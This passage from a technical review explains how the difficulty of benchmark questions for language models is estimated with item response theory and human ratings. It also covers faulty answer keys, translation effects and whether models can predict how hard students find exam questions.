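The Rasch model assumes that success rises equally steeply with ability on every question. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a for each question:

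P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

A question with a high *a* sharply separates stronger models from weaker ones. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains that a low *a* produces a flat curve, meaning that even some strong models failed the question.

With this addition, we can no longer rank questions by the difficulty number alone, because a question with a lower number can be much harder for a weak model. Suppose question X has difficulty 0 and discrimination 2, and question Y has difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 0.5. A model with ability 1 solves X 88% of the time and Y 56%, but a model with ability −2 solves X only 2% of the time and Y 22%.

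The three-parameter model adds a guessing rate c, the chance of success for a solver with almost no ability:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

For a multiple-choice question with four options, the guessing parameter c might be 0.25. If the discrimination parameter a is 1, a solver with ability 1 then has a 45% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 2, up from 27% when c is 0.

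Adding parameters to a statistical model never worsens its best fit to past results, but the larger model needs more data. Sun and colleagues compared the models with and without a discrimination parameter, using a criterion that penalises each added parameter. The criterion favoured the simpler model for 21 of their 25 benchmarks. Most of those benchmarks had results from only 12 language models, which is very little data for estimating two numbers per question. The comparison is a good reason to use the Rasch model on data of this size, but it doesn't show that all questions discriminate equally well.

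### How Easy2Hard-Bench got its labels

*Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used these methods to put difficulty labels on six sets of problems. The labels for competition mathematics, programming contests and chess puzzles come from people's results. The results of thousands of language models on a public leaderboard provided the labels for the other three sets, which are GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), ARC (school science questions, unrelated to the ARC grid puzzles) and Winogrande (common-sense questions about what a word refers to).

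The mathematics competitions publish the percentage of students who solved each problem. These percentages are not comparable across contests, because an invitational contest attracts stronger students than an open one. Ding and colleagues fitted several IRT models and found that the Rasch model, with a guessing rate where needed, worked best for their data.

Programmers and chess players improve over time, so the difficulty ratings for the programming and chess problems come from Glicko-2, a rating system for games. It treats each attempt as a match between the person and the problem. When a low-rated player solves a puzzle, the puzzle's rating falls. Each rating has an uncertainty estimate, which shrinks as results accumulate.

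All the labels are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A word problem about two people frosting cupcakes has a difficulty of 0.13, and a problem about the number of distinct integers in a 16 × 16 table has a difficulty of 0.78. A chess problem and a mathematics problem that are both labeled 0.4 may not be equally hard, because the two scales aren't based on a shared group of solvers.

Ding and colleagues didn't further check the labels based on human results, which they considered reliable enough. For the other three sets (GSM8K, ARC and Winogrande), they showed 50 people pairs of problems and asked which was harder. Each person judged ten pairs per set, so each set had 100 pairs with five votes each. When the majority chose the problem with the lower difficulty label as harder, the researchers counted the gap between the two labels as the size of the error. The votes agreed with the labels best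 on GSM8K. Many participants said they couldn't easily rank the ARC and Winogrande pairs, so disagreement there may reflect uncertain votes as much as bad labels. GPT-4 Turbo also judged 2,000 pairs, and its choices matched people's less well than the IRT labels did.

### When models disagree about the order

All Rasch labels rely on the strong assumption that every solver finds the questions hard in the same order. Solvers of any ability are less likely to answer a question correctly if it has a higher difficulty.

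Models M and N from the earlier example with questions A to E violate this assumption. M solves E 80% of the time and B only 40%, so E must have the lower difficulty. N solves B 85% of the time and E only 20%, so B must have the lower difficulty. No single scale can satisfy both. If a computer fits the Rasch model to all five questions anyway, it produces a compromise:

| | M on B | M on E | N on B | N on E |
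|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual pass rate | 40% | 80% | 85% | 20% |
| Rasch estimate | 70% | 58% | 55% | 42% |

Each estimate is wrong by 22 to 30 points, and the estimates for M rank the two questions in the wrong order. More attempts would not help, because the errors don't come from chance.

Adding discrimination doesn't solve the problem either. It allows the order of the questions to differ between strong and weak models, as with X and Y, but a model with higher ability must still do better on every question. M does better than N on E but worse on B. Fitting both results requires giving one of the questions a negative discrimination, which means success on it falls as ability rises.

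Sun and colleagues measured how often real results break the common order. They ranked each benchmark's questions by average success, then counted how often an individual model did worse on the easier question of a pair. This happened 6% of the time for a set of logic puzzles, 12% for the 2025 AIME competition and 25% for the science questions of GPQA. A random order would give about 50%. Some of these reversals are due to chance, since models made as few as four attempts per question. Sun and colleagues accept benchmarks with up to 30% reversals. Questions A to E would pass, because only four of 18 comparisons (22%) are reversed, leaving out the comparison between D and E, which tie on average. A benchmark can therefore meet the standard even when particular questions are hard for one model and easy for another.

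Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025), in *JE-IRT*, conclude that questions have no universal order of difficulty. They fitted the two-parameter model to results from 112 models on ten benchmarks, allowing negative discriminations, and found that many questions had a discrimination near or below zero. On two mathematics benchmarks, models with higher overall accuracy regularly missed questions that less accurate models solved.

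This second finding is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the Rasch model also predicts such cases. If a strong model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly and a weak one has a 40% chance, the weak model will be right and the strong one wrong 16% of the time. Frequent negative discriminations are harder to reconcile with a shared order of difficulty, although wrong answer keys can also produce them.

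### Several abilities

The usual reply is to give each model more than one ability. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) describes a version in which each question has a weight for every ability. With two abilities, weights w₁ and w₂, and a difficulty d,

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁ × ability₁ + w₂ × ability₂ − d)))

This fits B and E. Suppose the first ability is carrying out long calculations and the second is finding unusual ideas. M has abilities of 1.4 and −0.4, and N has −1.4 and 1.7. If E depends only on the first ability, B only on the second, and d is 0 for both, the formula gives the four actual pass rates to the nearest percentage point.

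In this formula, a surplus of one ability can make up for a lack of the other. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) contrasts it with a version that calculates a chance of success for each ability and multiplies the chances. A model with a 90% chance of meeting one requirement and a 30% chance of meeting another then succeeds 27% of the time. The multiplying version is more plausible for questions where every requirement is essential.

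With more than one ability, questions no longer have a single order of difficulty, as with demand profiles, so d can't be used to tell whether B or E is harder in general. The model also has many more numbers to estimate. With only two solvers, a model with two abilities can reproduce any table of pass rates between 0 and 100%, so the perfect fit for M and N is not evidence that the two abilities exist.

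Even with plenty of data, the abilities have no fixed meaning. Shang, Tang and He (2026) note in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* that the results determine the abilities only up to a linear transformation. In the example, a computer could replace "calculation" and "ideas" with their sum and difference, adjust the weights, and make the same predictions.

Shang and colleagues used the text of the questions to estimate which abilities each one required, then predicted results on new questions in 11 kinds of task. When they compared language models on the same question, predictions based on several abilities were consistently better than those from a Rasch-style model. The advantage was less consistent when they ranked questions by difficulty for one language model. Rankings learned from one kind of task were often close to chance when applied to another. Even these figures are favourable,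 because they are the 90th percentile of the results across questions or models rather than the average.

How much the extra abilities matter depends on the benchmark and the models. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that one ability may be enough for language models, because they all learn mainly by predicting internet text. Paquin and Jain tested this on MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They estimated two abilities for each of 1,000 models, one for science and mathematics subjects and one for the rest. The two abilities correlated at 0.965, but separating them still improved predictions of held-out results.

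The correlation is this high partly because the models range from 3.2 million to over 180 billion parameters, and the largest are better than the smallest at almost everything. Among models of similar strength, specialised skills account for more of the difference. Even in this collection, about 22% of the top 50 models for science and mathematics were not among the 50 with the best overall scores.

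### Few models, or closely related ones

Difficulty estimates can be unstable even when the common-order assumption is roughly true, because benchmarks often have far more questions than solvers. Tests of people usually have the opposite ratio. Takayama and Shimizu point out that running the same model again reduces the noise in its results but doesn't add a solver.

Sun and colleagues removed each of their 12 models in turn and estimated the difficulties again. For every benchmark, the new rankings had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the original, and the lowest single correlation was 0.91. This is a mild test because each new ranking still uses 11 of the same 12 models.

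Paquin and Jain split their 1,000 model entries into two random halves, and the difficulties calculated from the two halves correlated at 0.992. But the entries include only 869 distinct models and 50 combinations of model family and size, so each half probably contained close relatives of most models in the other. The result shows that the estimates are precise for this mix of families, but different questions could still be hard for a new family with different training.

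### Questions that everyone passes or fails

If every model fails a question, step 2 of the fitting procedure has no finite solution, because raising the difficulty always fits the results slightly better. The estimate goes to infinity, or to minus infinity if every model succeeds. Sun and colleagues avoid this by assuming in advance that most difficulties are fairly close to zero. This keeps the estimates finite, but the results still don't show which of two unsolved questions is harder. Failure shares have the same limitation, and researchers are often most interested in the questions these methods can't separate.

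Sun and colleagues use 4p(1 − p) as a rough measure of how informative a question is, where p is the question's average pass rate across the models. The value is 1 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.36 at 90% and 0 at 100%. The average over questions ranged from 0.43 for a set of school science questions to 0.87 for the 2023 AMC, an American mathematics competition. Adding more models helps only if some of them solve questions that the others don't.

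### Translated questions

A difficulty estimate may also apply to only one version of a question. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested about 100 language models of under 20 billion parameters on two translated benchmarks, one with 250 arithmetic word problems in 11 languages and the other with 400 MMLU questions in seven. They fitted the one-, two- and three-parameter item response models separately for each language.

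When the Rasch model was used to rank the arithmetic problems by difficulty in each language, the average correlation between two languages' rankings was 0.50. The correlation was 0.72 for German and Russian but 0.19 for French and Telugu. A typical problem's rank, out of 250, had a standard deviation of 48 places across languages. For MMLU, the average correlation was 0.52, and the rankings of science questions were more consistent across languages than those of other questions.

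The additional parameters were less stable across languages than difficulty. Guessing rates correlated at about 0.35, and discriminations at only about 0.10. Within one language, estimates from two separate halves of the models agreed well, so noise is not the main explanation. After allowing for some languages being harder overall, Dhar and colleagues found that particular questions accounted for much of the instability. Small models may have trouble reading some of these languages, which would add difficulty unrelated to the mathematics.

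### Faulty questions

Every calculation in this section treats a failure as a sign of difficulty, but models also fail when a question is ambiguous or its answer key is wrong. A wrong key can even make weaker models outscore stronger ones on that question, because strong models that find the true answer are marked wrong, while weaker ones may happen to choose the answer in the key.

The risk is greatest when someone selects questions because models fail them. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* uses one AI agent to write questions and another to attempt them. Whenever the second agent succeeds, the first writes a harder version. This process favours ambiguous questions, since they also cause failures. The checking agent described earlier is meant to catch them and returns defective versions to the first agent. If the first agent can't produce a valid harder question, the process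 keeps the last valid version, even if the second agent solved it. The check makes failures better evidence of difficulty, but the checking agent is also a language model and may overlook defects.

Benchmarks vetted by experts can contain errors too. Mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very difficult problems from the research group Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected version of June 12 addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in the three lower tiers, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in the hardest tier.

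So 19 of the original 50 problems in the hardest tier were faulty. If each error made the stored answer wrong, a perfect solver would have failed all 19, and any measure based on failures would have ranked them among the hardest in the benchmark.

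## Do models fail on the problems that people find hard?

Estimating difficulty from models' failures requires results from many models, so researchers often use labels that people have already given to the questions. A school grade or competition level is easy to look up and doesn't change when a new model appears. But it can rank questions by their difficulty for a language model only if models tend to fail more often on questions with higher labels. This depends partly on whether the label records someone's opinion of how hard the question should be or how well people actually did on it.

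### Ratings that record opinions

A school grade shows when pupils usually learn a topic, which is only indirect evidence of difficulty. An eighth-grader may find an eighth-grade question about a single fact easier than a third-grader finds a third-grade puzzle. Expert scores are more direct evidence. For ARC, a set of school science questions, annotators rated overall difficulty from 1 (easy) to 3 (hard). They also used two scales from education research: Bloom's taxonomy, which runs from remembering to evaluating, and Depth of Knowledge, which runs from recall to extended thinking.

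In competition mathematics, the most common scale comes from Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), a company that prepares students for contests. AoPS Wiki's *Competition ratings* runs from 1, for the easiest school contests, to 10, for historically hard olympiad problems. Anyone with competition experience can help improve it. The scale mostly rates positions in an exam, not individual problems. The Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, has two sessions of six problems each. The first two problems in each session are at level 7, the next two at level 8 and the last two at level 9, regardless of which problems appear that year. According to the page, many ratings are "not directly comparable" between contests. The page also puts Problem 13 of the AIME at level 5 in one list and level 6 in another.

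Evan Chen, a coach of the US team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), rates individual problems in multiples of 5 from 0 to 60 in *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (Chen, 2025). A 5 is the easiest problem that could appear at the IMO, and perhaps fewer than five contestants would solve a 50. The ratings assume a well-trained student and count tedious details as part of the difficulty. Chen calls them personal opinions and tells readers not to take them seriously. An earlier post, *MOHS was a mistake* (Chen, 2024), observes that students find it hard to think clearly when they argue about how difficult problems are.

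Ratings based on opinion can also leave problems out. *FAQs for Subjective Ratings (MOHs)* describes a forum user's ratings, modelled on Chen's, which cover only problems the user has solved, so the problems this user finds hardest have no rating.

### Measured performance

The alternative is to record how people did on the question. Exam boards publish the share of examinees who succeeded or the average score. *AMC & AIME Problems by Difficulty*, from LIVE by Po-Shen Loh, rates American school competition problems using attempts on a teaching platform and a method similar to the Elo ratings of chess players.

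Chen values such statistics because problem-setters who have thought about a problem for weeks start to find it easier than contestants will. But the statistics also depend on the exam. IMO contestants get four and a half hours a day to solve three problems, each worth seven points. In 2017 the average score was 2.304 on the second problem and 0.042 on the third, yet Chen rates both at 40. Graders marked the second problem generously, and many students spent so long on it that they had little time for the third. When Chen later gave the third problem to students on its own, many of them solved it.

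*Psychometric Alignment* (2024) compares people and models more directly. It fits one item response model to people's answers and another to language models' answers to the same questions, then correlates the two sets of difficulties. In simulations, the correlation stayed high when one group was larger or more able than the other, as long as both groups found the same questions hard. The method requires people's answers to every question, which most AI benchmarks don't have, so most comparisons use weaker evidence.

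### Thousands of models and eight benchmarks

Kordi and colleagues made one of the largest comparisons. For each of their six main benchmarks, they took the results of between 4,354 and 5,870 models from a public leaderboard and estimated question difficulty with the Rasch model. They then correlated these difficulties with what they call human-based measures, such as school grade, expert ratings, solution length and number of steps, and added two smaller benchmarks. Most of the rank correlations were between −0.3 and 0.3. These are the most notable exceptions and some of the weaker results:

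| Benchmark | Measure | Correlation with difficulty for models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | Answer length | 0.56 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | Number of steps | 0.49 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | Question length | 0.42 |
| MATH | Number of steps | −0.08 |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | Answer length | −0.13 |
| GPQA-Extended (graduate science) | Answer length | −0.17 |
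| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | Answer length | −0.28 |

The 0.56 is uncertain because a caption in the paper's appendix describes the correlation with answer length as consistently negative. For ARC, all the measures, including grade and expert scores, had weak positive correlations. For MMLU-Pro, which labels some questions as high-school or college level, the correlations were mostly near zero or negative.

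Kordi and colleagues conclude that the tasks language models find hard differ from those people consider hard. The low correlations can't be due to testing too few models, since difficulties estimated from a random quarter of the models rank the questions almost identically. But none of the measures they compared is based on how many people answered correctly. Answer length and number of steps are properties of the written solution, and school grade depends on the curriculum. The low correlations could therefore mean that people and models find different questions hard, or that these measures don't predict difficulty well for people either.

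Range restriction also affects the MATH results. The benchmark has five difficulty levels, but the leaderboard uses only the 1,324 problems at level 5, the hardest, so its results can't show whether models do worse at higher levels. The near-zero correlation for the number of steps also applies only within level 5. But if the 0.56 for answer length is right, the problems still varied enough for that measure to show a clear relation.

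### Scores from the Putnam

The sharpest contrast between people and models comes from *How Hard is Math?* (Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman, July 2026), which used real competition scores. The study first gave six language models 1,000 problems from each of two collections, HARP (levels 1 to 6 on the AoPS scale) and Omni-MATH (levels 1 to 9). It recorded whether each solution was correct, how long it was, and how probable its tokens were. Several of these measures had Pearson correlations of about 0.35 to 0.40 with the rated level.

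The next test used 360 Putnam problems, all at levels 7 to 9. The models' correlations with level fell below 0.10, while the correlation for human scores was 0.80 (ignoring the sign, since scores fall as levels rise). Human accuracy declined steadily from level 7 to 9, but the models' accuracy stayed about the same.

The 0.80 correlation partly reflects the exam's design. The Putnam levels follow problem position, so the correlation shows that contestants score lower on later problems. This is partly because organisers put harder problems later, but contestants may also run short of time or assume that a late problem is beyond them, as with the IMO in 2017. The models received each problem separately, so the order of the exam couldn't affect them.

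The models were also weak by current standards. Five had between 7 and 27 billion parameters, the sixth was GPT-4o mini, and none was a reasoning model. When a model solves very few problems, the correlation between difficulty and success can be weak even if its success rate falls steeply as problems get harder. Suppose a model solves 10% of the problems at level 7, 5% at level 8 and 2% at level 9, with equal numbers of problems at each level. Its success rate falls by four-fifths, but the correlation between level and success is only 0.14 in magnitude.

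Errors in marking the answers would weaken the correlation further. Helzerman and colleagues used a language model to check the answers, and in earlier tests it had agreed with human graders 86% of the time. If it misjudged 14% of right answers and 14% of wrong ones, the success rates in this example would appear to be 21%, 18% and 15%, and the correlation would fall to 0.06.

### How much range restriction explains

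Even without marking errors or near-zero success rates, the correlation should fall when the sample covers only three levels. If the relation is a straight line with equal scatter around it, a correlation r in the full range becomes

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where u is the standard deviation of the levels in the narrow sample divided by the standard deviation in the full one. Levels spread evenly from 1 to 9 have a standard deviation of 2.58, and levels spread evenly from 7 to 9 have one of 0.82, so u is about 0.32. A correlation of 0.40 would then fall to 0.14.

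For accuracy, the expected correlation is even lower. On Omni-MATH, whether the models' answers were correct accounted for 4.7% of the variation in level, a correlation of about 0.22. The formula reduces this to 0.07, or to about 0.09 if Omni-MATH's levels cluster in the middle of the scale. Range restriction alone would therefore produce much of the drop on the Putnam, even if difficulty for people and difficulty for models were related in the same way on very hard problems as on easier ones.

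Human scores still correlate at 0.80 over the same three levels, which range restriction can't explain. Besides the effect of position, part of the reason is that each human score averages many contestants' results, while each model contributes only one right-or-wrong mark per problem, which is much noisier. A fairer comparison would combine many models and use problems from a wider range of difficulty.

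### Evidence from a wider range

*RIDE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this with 35 language models and 2,000 questions from DeepMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. The models' accuracy ranged from 13% to 95% and averaged 68%, so few of the results were near zero. A question's Rasch difficulty had a rank correlation of 0.34 with its level on the AoPS scale, and the plain share of failures gave the same correlation. With only the 11 Qwen models, the correlation fell to 0.28.

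This agreement is weak. Kendall's correlation, which depends on how often two measures order a pair of questions the same way, was 0.25. So when two questions have different levels, the higher-level one is harder for the models a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

When Li, Xu and colleagues averaged accuracy within each level, the rank correlation between level and accuracy was −0.52, in the expected direction. The published coefficients imply that there were ten levels. With that few, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about one time in eight, so the averages add little to the question-level result. The levels also seem to have been assigned by a language model applying the AoPS standard. If so, the 0.34 measures agreement with a model's imitation of human ratings.

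Epoch AI compared model results with human difficulty ratings of individual olympiad problems. It put problems from the 2025 AIME, USAMO (the US national olympiad) and IMO on one scale, using position in the exam for the AIME problems and Chen's ratings for the olympiad problems.

| Level | Problems | Results in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | AIME problems 1 to 13 | Several models above 95% at each level |
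| 6 | Four AIME problems | Best score 69%, by GPT-5 |
| 7 | Five olympiad problems | At least one model solved each problem |
| 8 | Four olympiad problems | Experimental systems solved the two from the IMO |
| 9 | Two olympiad problems | No recorded solutions |

Models succeed less often as the human difficulty rating rises, much as students would. The evidence is strongest when comparing the bottom of the scale with the top, because the upper levels contain so few problems. Epoch AI added two IMO problems from 2024, rated 8 and 9, and a public version of Google's Deep Think failed all ten attempts at each. Newer models have since solved harder problems, so success now drops at a higher level. At levels 2 to 5, the best models made too few errors to determine whether the order of difficulty is the same for them as for people.

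Results from school tests are mixed. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compared the probability that each model gave to the correct option with students' success. In this comparison, the correlations were highest on a set of reading questions for intermediate learners of English, where they ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 depending on the model. On scales from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US programme of school tests, the correlations were mostly low, and few differed clearly from zero. Some of those scales had few questions, so the study could have missed a moderate correlation.

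Human and model performance agree to a similar degree when whole tasks are compared. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gave people and nine language models the same annotation work, such as labelling the sentiment of a text, ranking documents by relevance or scoring how similar two sentences are. Models tended to do well on the tasks that people did well, with a rank correlation of 0.52 across 19 combinations of task and language.

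The tasks in *HUME* involve little of the reasoning that mathematics problems require, and the correlation doesn't show whether people and models fail on the same items within a task. The tasks also use different scoring methods, and a method that gives everyone high scores would raise the correlation. Faulty tasks could also raise it. In one task, annotators chose the emotion expressed in short texts and matched the official labels only 46% of the time. El Assadi and colleagues attribute this to texts that fit several emotions. If models also do poorly on ambiguous items, people and models appear to share a difficulty that comes from the labels.

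On mathematics collections with a wide range of levels, correlations for single questions are mostly between 0.3 and 0.4. Human ratings can separate primary-school arithmetic from olympiad problems for almost any model, but they are unreliable for ranking questions a level or two apart. Kordi and colleagues found even lower correlations for ARC and MMLU-Pro, which neither a shortage of models nor a single difficulty level explains. Data on how many people answer those questions correctly would show whether the school labels explain the low correlations.

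### Two questions in opposite orders

Kordi and colleagues give examples from MMLU-Pro in which models do worse on a high-school statistics question than on a college biology question. In the statistics question, the solver has to find the smallest sample that would let a polling organisation predict each candidate's share of the vote to within 2.5 percentage points with 95% confidence. In the biology question, the solver has to name the class of an enzyme that moves a nitrogen group from one molecule to another.

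| Question | School label | Difficulty for models | Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size for a poll | High school | Hardest tenth | Both wrong |
| Class of enzyme | College | Easiest tenth | Both right |

The enzyme question mainly tests vocabulary. An enzyme that transfers a group is a transferase, and "transferase" is one of the ten options. Someone who has never studied biology might miss it, but a language model's training data includes many biology texts.

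The polling question needs a formula, accurate arithmetic and careful rounding:

n = 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.025)² = 1,536.64

A sample of 1,536 is slightly too small, so the answer is 1,537. The options include both numbers, along with 39 and 40, the results of rounding 39.2 down or up after forgetting to square it. A model that knows the topic well can still choose the wrong option.

People would not necessarily find the polling question easier. The labels record where the topics are taught, and many high-school students would probably choose 1,536 too. The example shows that the label is a poor guide to difficulty for models, but without students' results it doesn't prove that people and models differ.

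Another of Kordi and colleagues' examples is harder to explain. It is a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. The correct answer, that the ball speeds up, is among the options, but the question is in the hardest tenth of ARC for models. A wrong answer key could explain such a failure. Kordi and colleagues reviewed samples from the hardest groups and found five wrong labels in the hardest tenth of GSM8K, but no systematic mislabelling.

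### Why the orders differ

The enzyme question suggests that people and models find different problems hard partly because they have learned different things. Human ratings often treat advanced knowledge as a source of difficulty. On Chen's scale, a problem that is simple only for students who know projective geometry should get a 15. A model trained on a large share of the world's mathematics texts may not lack that knowledge. It may still have trouble searching for an approach or carrying out a long calculation without a mistake, as in the polling question.

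Familiarity with particular problems can affect difficulty even more than general knowledge does. Chen quotes the olympiad trainer Arthur Engel, who wrote that a problem "changes from impossible to trivial" for a student who has practised a related one. Chen solved the first problem of the 2005 IMO immediately, partly because of experience with a later American problem. Chen still rated it 20, unusually high for a first problem, because the IMO's statistics showed that strong students had missed it. Similarly, a model that has memorised the solution to a competition problem can solve it even if most contestants could not, yet fail on an easier problem that is less familiar.

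Li, Xu and colleagues found signs of this when they reworded questions. In one original question, a table tennis tournament has twice as many right-handed players as left-handed ones, everyone plays everyone else once, and the left-handers together win 40% more games than the right-handers. The solver has to find the total number of games, which is 36. The reworded version names the two groups R and L and states that R = 2L, which should make the problem slightly easier to set up. Qwen2.5 72B solved the original but not the reworded version.

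Li, Xu and colleagues repeated the test on a larger set of rewrites that changed only the surface of the question, such as its wording, numbers or irrelevant details. Accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on easy questions, 13 on medium ones and 19 on hard ones. These drops are probably larger than ordinary rewording would cause, because the researchers had trained the rewriting model to produce versions that models find harder. They also assumed, but did not test, that people would find the original and rewritten questions equally hard. The full set of rewrites, which included deeper changes, barely affected some stronger models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored the same on both competitions before and after the rewrites.

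How a problem is presented can also affect its difficulty. Many competition problems include diagrams. Contestants see these on the page, but the models in the Putnam study, which also attempted the HARP and Omni-MATH problems, received them as code in Asymptote, a programming language for drawing figures. The models had to work out each figure from coordinates and commands, and human ratings don't account for that work. Helzerman and colleagues found that the models had more trouble with such problems. In HARP, accuracy alone accounted for 13.5% of the variation in rated level, and accuracy together with the presence of drawing code accounted for 17.2%. In Omni-MATH, taking the presence of code into account made almost no difference.

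## Can a model tell how hard a problem is?

A model that fails on different problems from people might still predict which ones people find hard, as a teacher can predict pupils' mistakes without making them. Developers could then use the model to estimate the difficulty of new questions that nobody has attempted. Predicting which questions the model itself will fail is a separate ability, useful for deciding when to use more computation or call a stronger model. Even if a model's stated judgements are poor, researchers may be able to extract information about difficulty from the numbers it computes while reading a question.

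### Rating exam questions

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked 21 models to rate the difficulty of questions from four exams. The models saw each question with its correct answer. The researchers compared the ratings with difficulties measured from students' results. Over 300 students answered each medical licensing question. The two SAT (US college admission) sets have only three difficulty levels: easy, medium and hard.

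The rank correlation averaged 0.28. GPT-4.1 did best at 0.44, while GPT-5, a stronger problem-solver, reached only 0.34. The last column of the table replaces the models' ratings with difficulties estimated from their actual errors, using a Rasch model fitted to their answers.

| Exam | Average of 21 models' ratings | GPT-4.1's ratings | GPT-5's ratings | Models' actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
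| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| SAT mathematics | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

Li and colleagues describe the models' actual errors as an even worse guide to students' difficulty than the models' ratings. The errors did worse than the better raters, such as GPT-4.1, but about as well as the average rater. The medical exam was also so easy for the models that their errors were little help in measuring its difficulty. Over 90% of the models correctly answered 70% of the questions in the third that students found hardest.

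The models' ratings agreed more with one another than with the students' results, so the models partly share mistakes, which averaging their ratings can't remove. On SAT mathematics, averaging the 14 best raters raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.66, and adding weaker ones lowered it again. On the medical exam, adding weaker raters lowered the correlation from the start.

Results from Brazil are similar. Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, had ten models rate 1,031 questions from the national secondary-school exam, and the highest rank correlation in their main comparison was 0.37. All the models underestimated difficulty, o3 by about three points on a ten-point scale. Adding a constant to the ratings would correct this without changing the order of the questions. Poor ranking is harder to fix. Llama 3 had the smallest typical error of the ten but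 a rank correlation of only 0.10, because it kept its ratings close to the middle of the scale. The researchers translated the questions into English and replaced diagrams with descriptions, which may have made the questions harder to rate.

### Simulated students

One possible remedy is to have the model rate questions while playing a weak, average or strong student, as Li and colleagues did. Each role helped with some models and exams and hurt with others. Averaging the ratings across roles worked better, raising the overall correlation from 0.28 to 0.35 and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. The researchers think averaging helped by reducing noise, since the models didn't behave much like the students they were playing. GPT-4o, for example, answered 95.2% of the medical questions correctly in its normal role and 96.0% as a weak student. The gains were largest on the SAT, where averaging also turned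 the three-level ratings into a finer scale, separating questions that had tied.

A more elaborate simulation did much better on US school mathematics. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, used 631 multiple-choice questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which publishes the share of students who answered each one correctly. They first asked ten open-weight models to estimate this share directly. The correlations with the true shares were all between −0.14 and 0.14, and GPT-4o did little better. They then simulated a class of 300 students for each question:

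1. The prompt gives the student's grade and describes one of NAEP's four levels of skill.
2. The model answers the question as that student.
3. The researchers repeat this for 75 students below the basic level, 105 at the basic level, 75 proficient and 45 advanced.
4. The share of correct answers is the predicted success rate.

The predictions, averaged over three Gemma models, correlated with real success rates at 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers picked the three models that had done best on the same questions. Averaging all ten models gave correlations of 0.72 to 0.74.

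Some models that were weaker at mathematics simulated students better. Gemma 2 9B, which solved 72% of the questions in its normal role, reached correlations of 0.61 to 0.74 depending on the grade, while Llama 3.3 70B solved 92% and did relatively poorly. Acquaye and colleagues suggest that a strong model has trouble reproducing a struggling student's errors. But mathematical ability can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 27B solved nearly the same share of questions (81% and 83%), yet Llama's correlations were 0.42 to 0.44 and Gemma's were above 0.70.

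Role-play may have worked better here than on the four exams because the researchers counted simulated answers, whereas Li and colleagues averaged a few ratings. The student descriptions were also more detailed, and most of the models were less capable. Some of the gain may not come from role-play, since 300 answers from a fairly weak model would give a precise pass rate even without it. The experiments did not include 300 attempts without role-play for comparison.

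The simulation predicts how many students will miss a question better than it predicts which wrong answer they will choose. The most popular wrong answer among simulated students matched the real one on 31% to 47% of questions, depending on the model. With four options, picking a wrong answer at random would match a third of the time. The method also did much worse on 150 questions from Eedi, a British mathematics platform, where Gemma 2 9B's rank correlation was 0.27, compared with 0.59 to 0.73 on the NAEP questions.

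### Comparing problems in pairs

People often find it easier to say which of two problems is harder than to give each a score. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Problem Difficulty Without Ground Truth Using Large Language Model Comparisons*, apply this idea to models. A model reads two problems and names the harder one without solving either. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking players from their matches, then gives each problem a score β such that

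P(problem i beats problem j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βᵢ − βⱼ)))

This is the Rasch formula with a second problem in place of the solver. Comparing every pair among 1,876 algebra problems would take about 1.76 million matches, but the scores stabilize after about 36 matches per problem, or 34,000 in total.

The scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.80 with human difficulty labels when o3 made the comparisons and 0.82 when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The rank correlations were 0.78 and 0.80, far higher than any in the exam studies that asked for direct ratings. But the comparison format explains little of this gap. When o3 rated the same problems directly from 1 to 10, its ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the scores from its comparisons.

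The kind of label probably matters more. The algebra problems come from Omni-MATH, whose labels follow the AoPS scale. For competitions missing from that scale, GPT-4o assigned the labels, using the listed competitions as examples. Some of the agreement is therefore between one language model and another. A model that recognises the style of a particular contest could also predict the label without judging how hard the problem is. The labels also cover a wider range of difficulty than most single exams.

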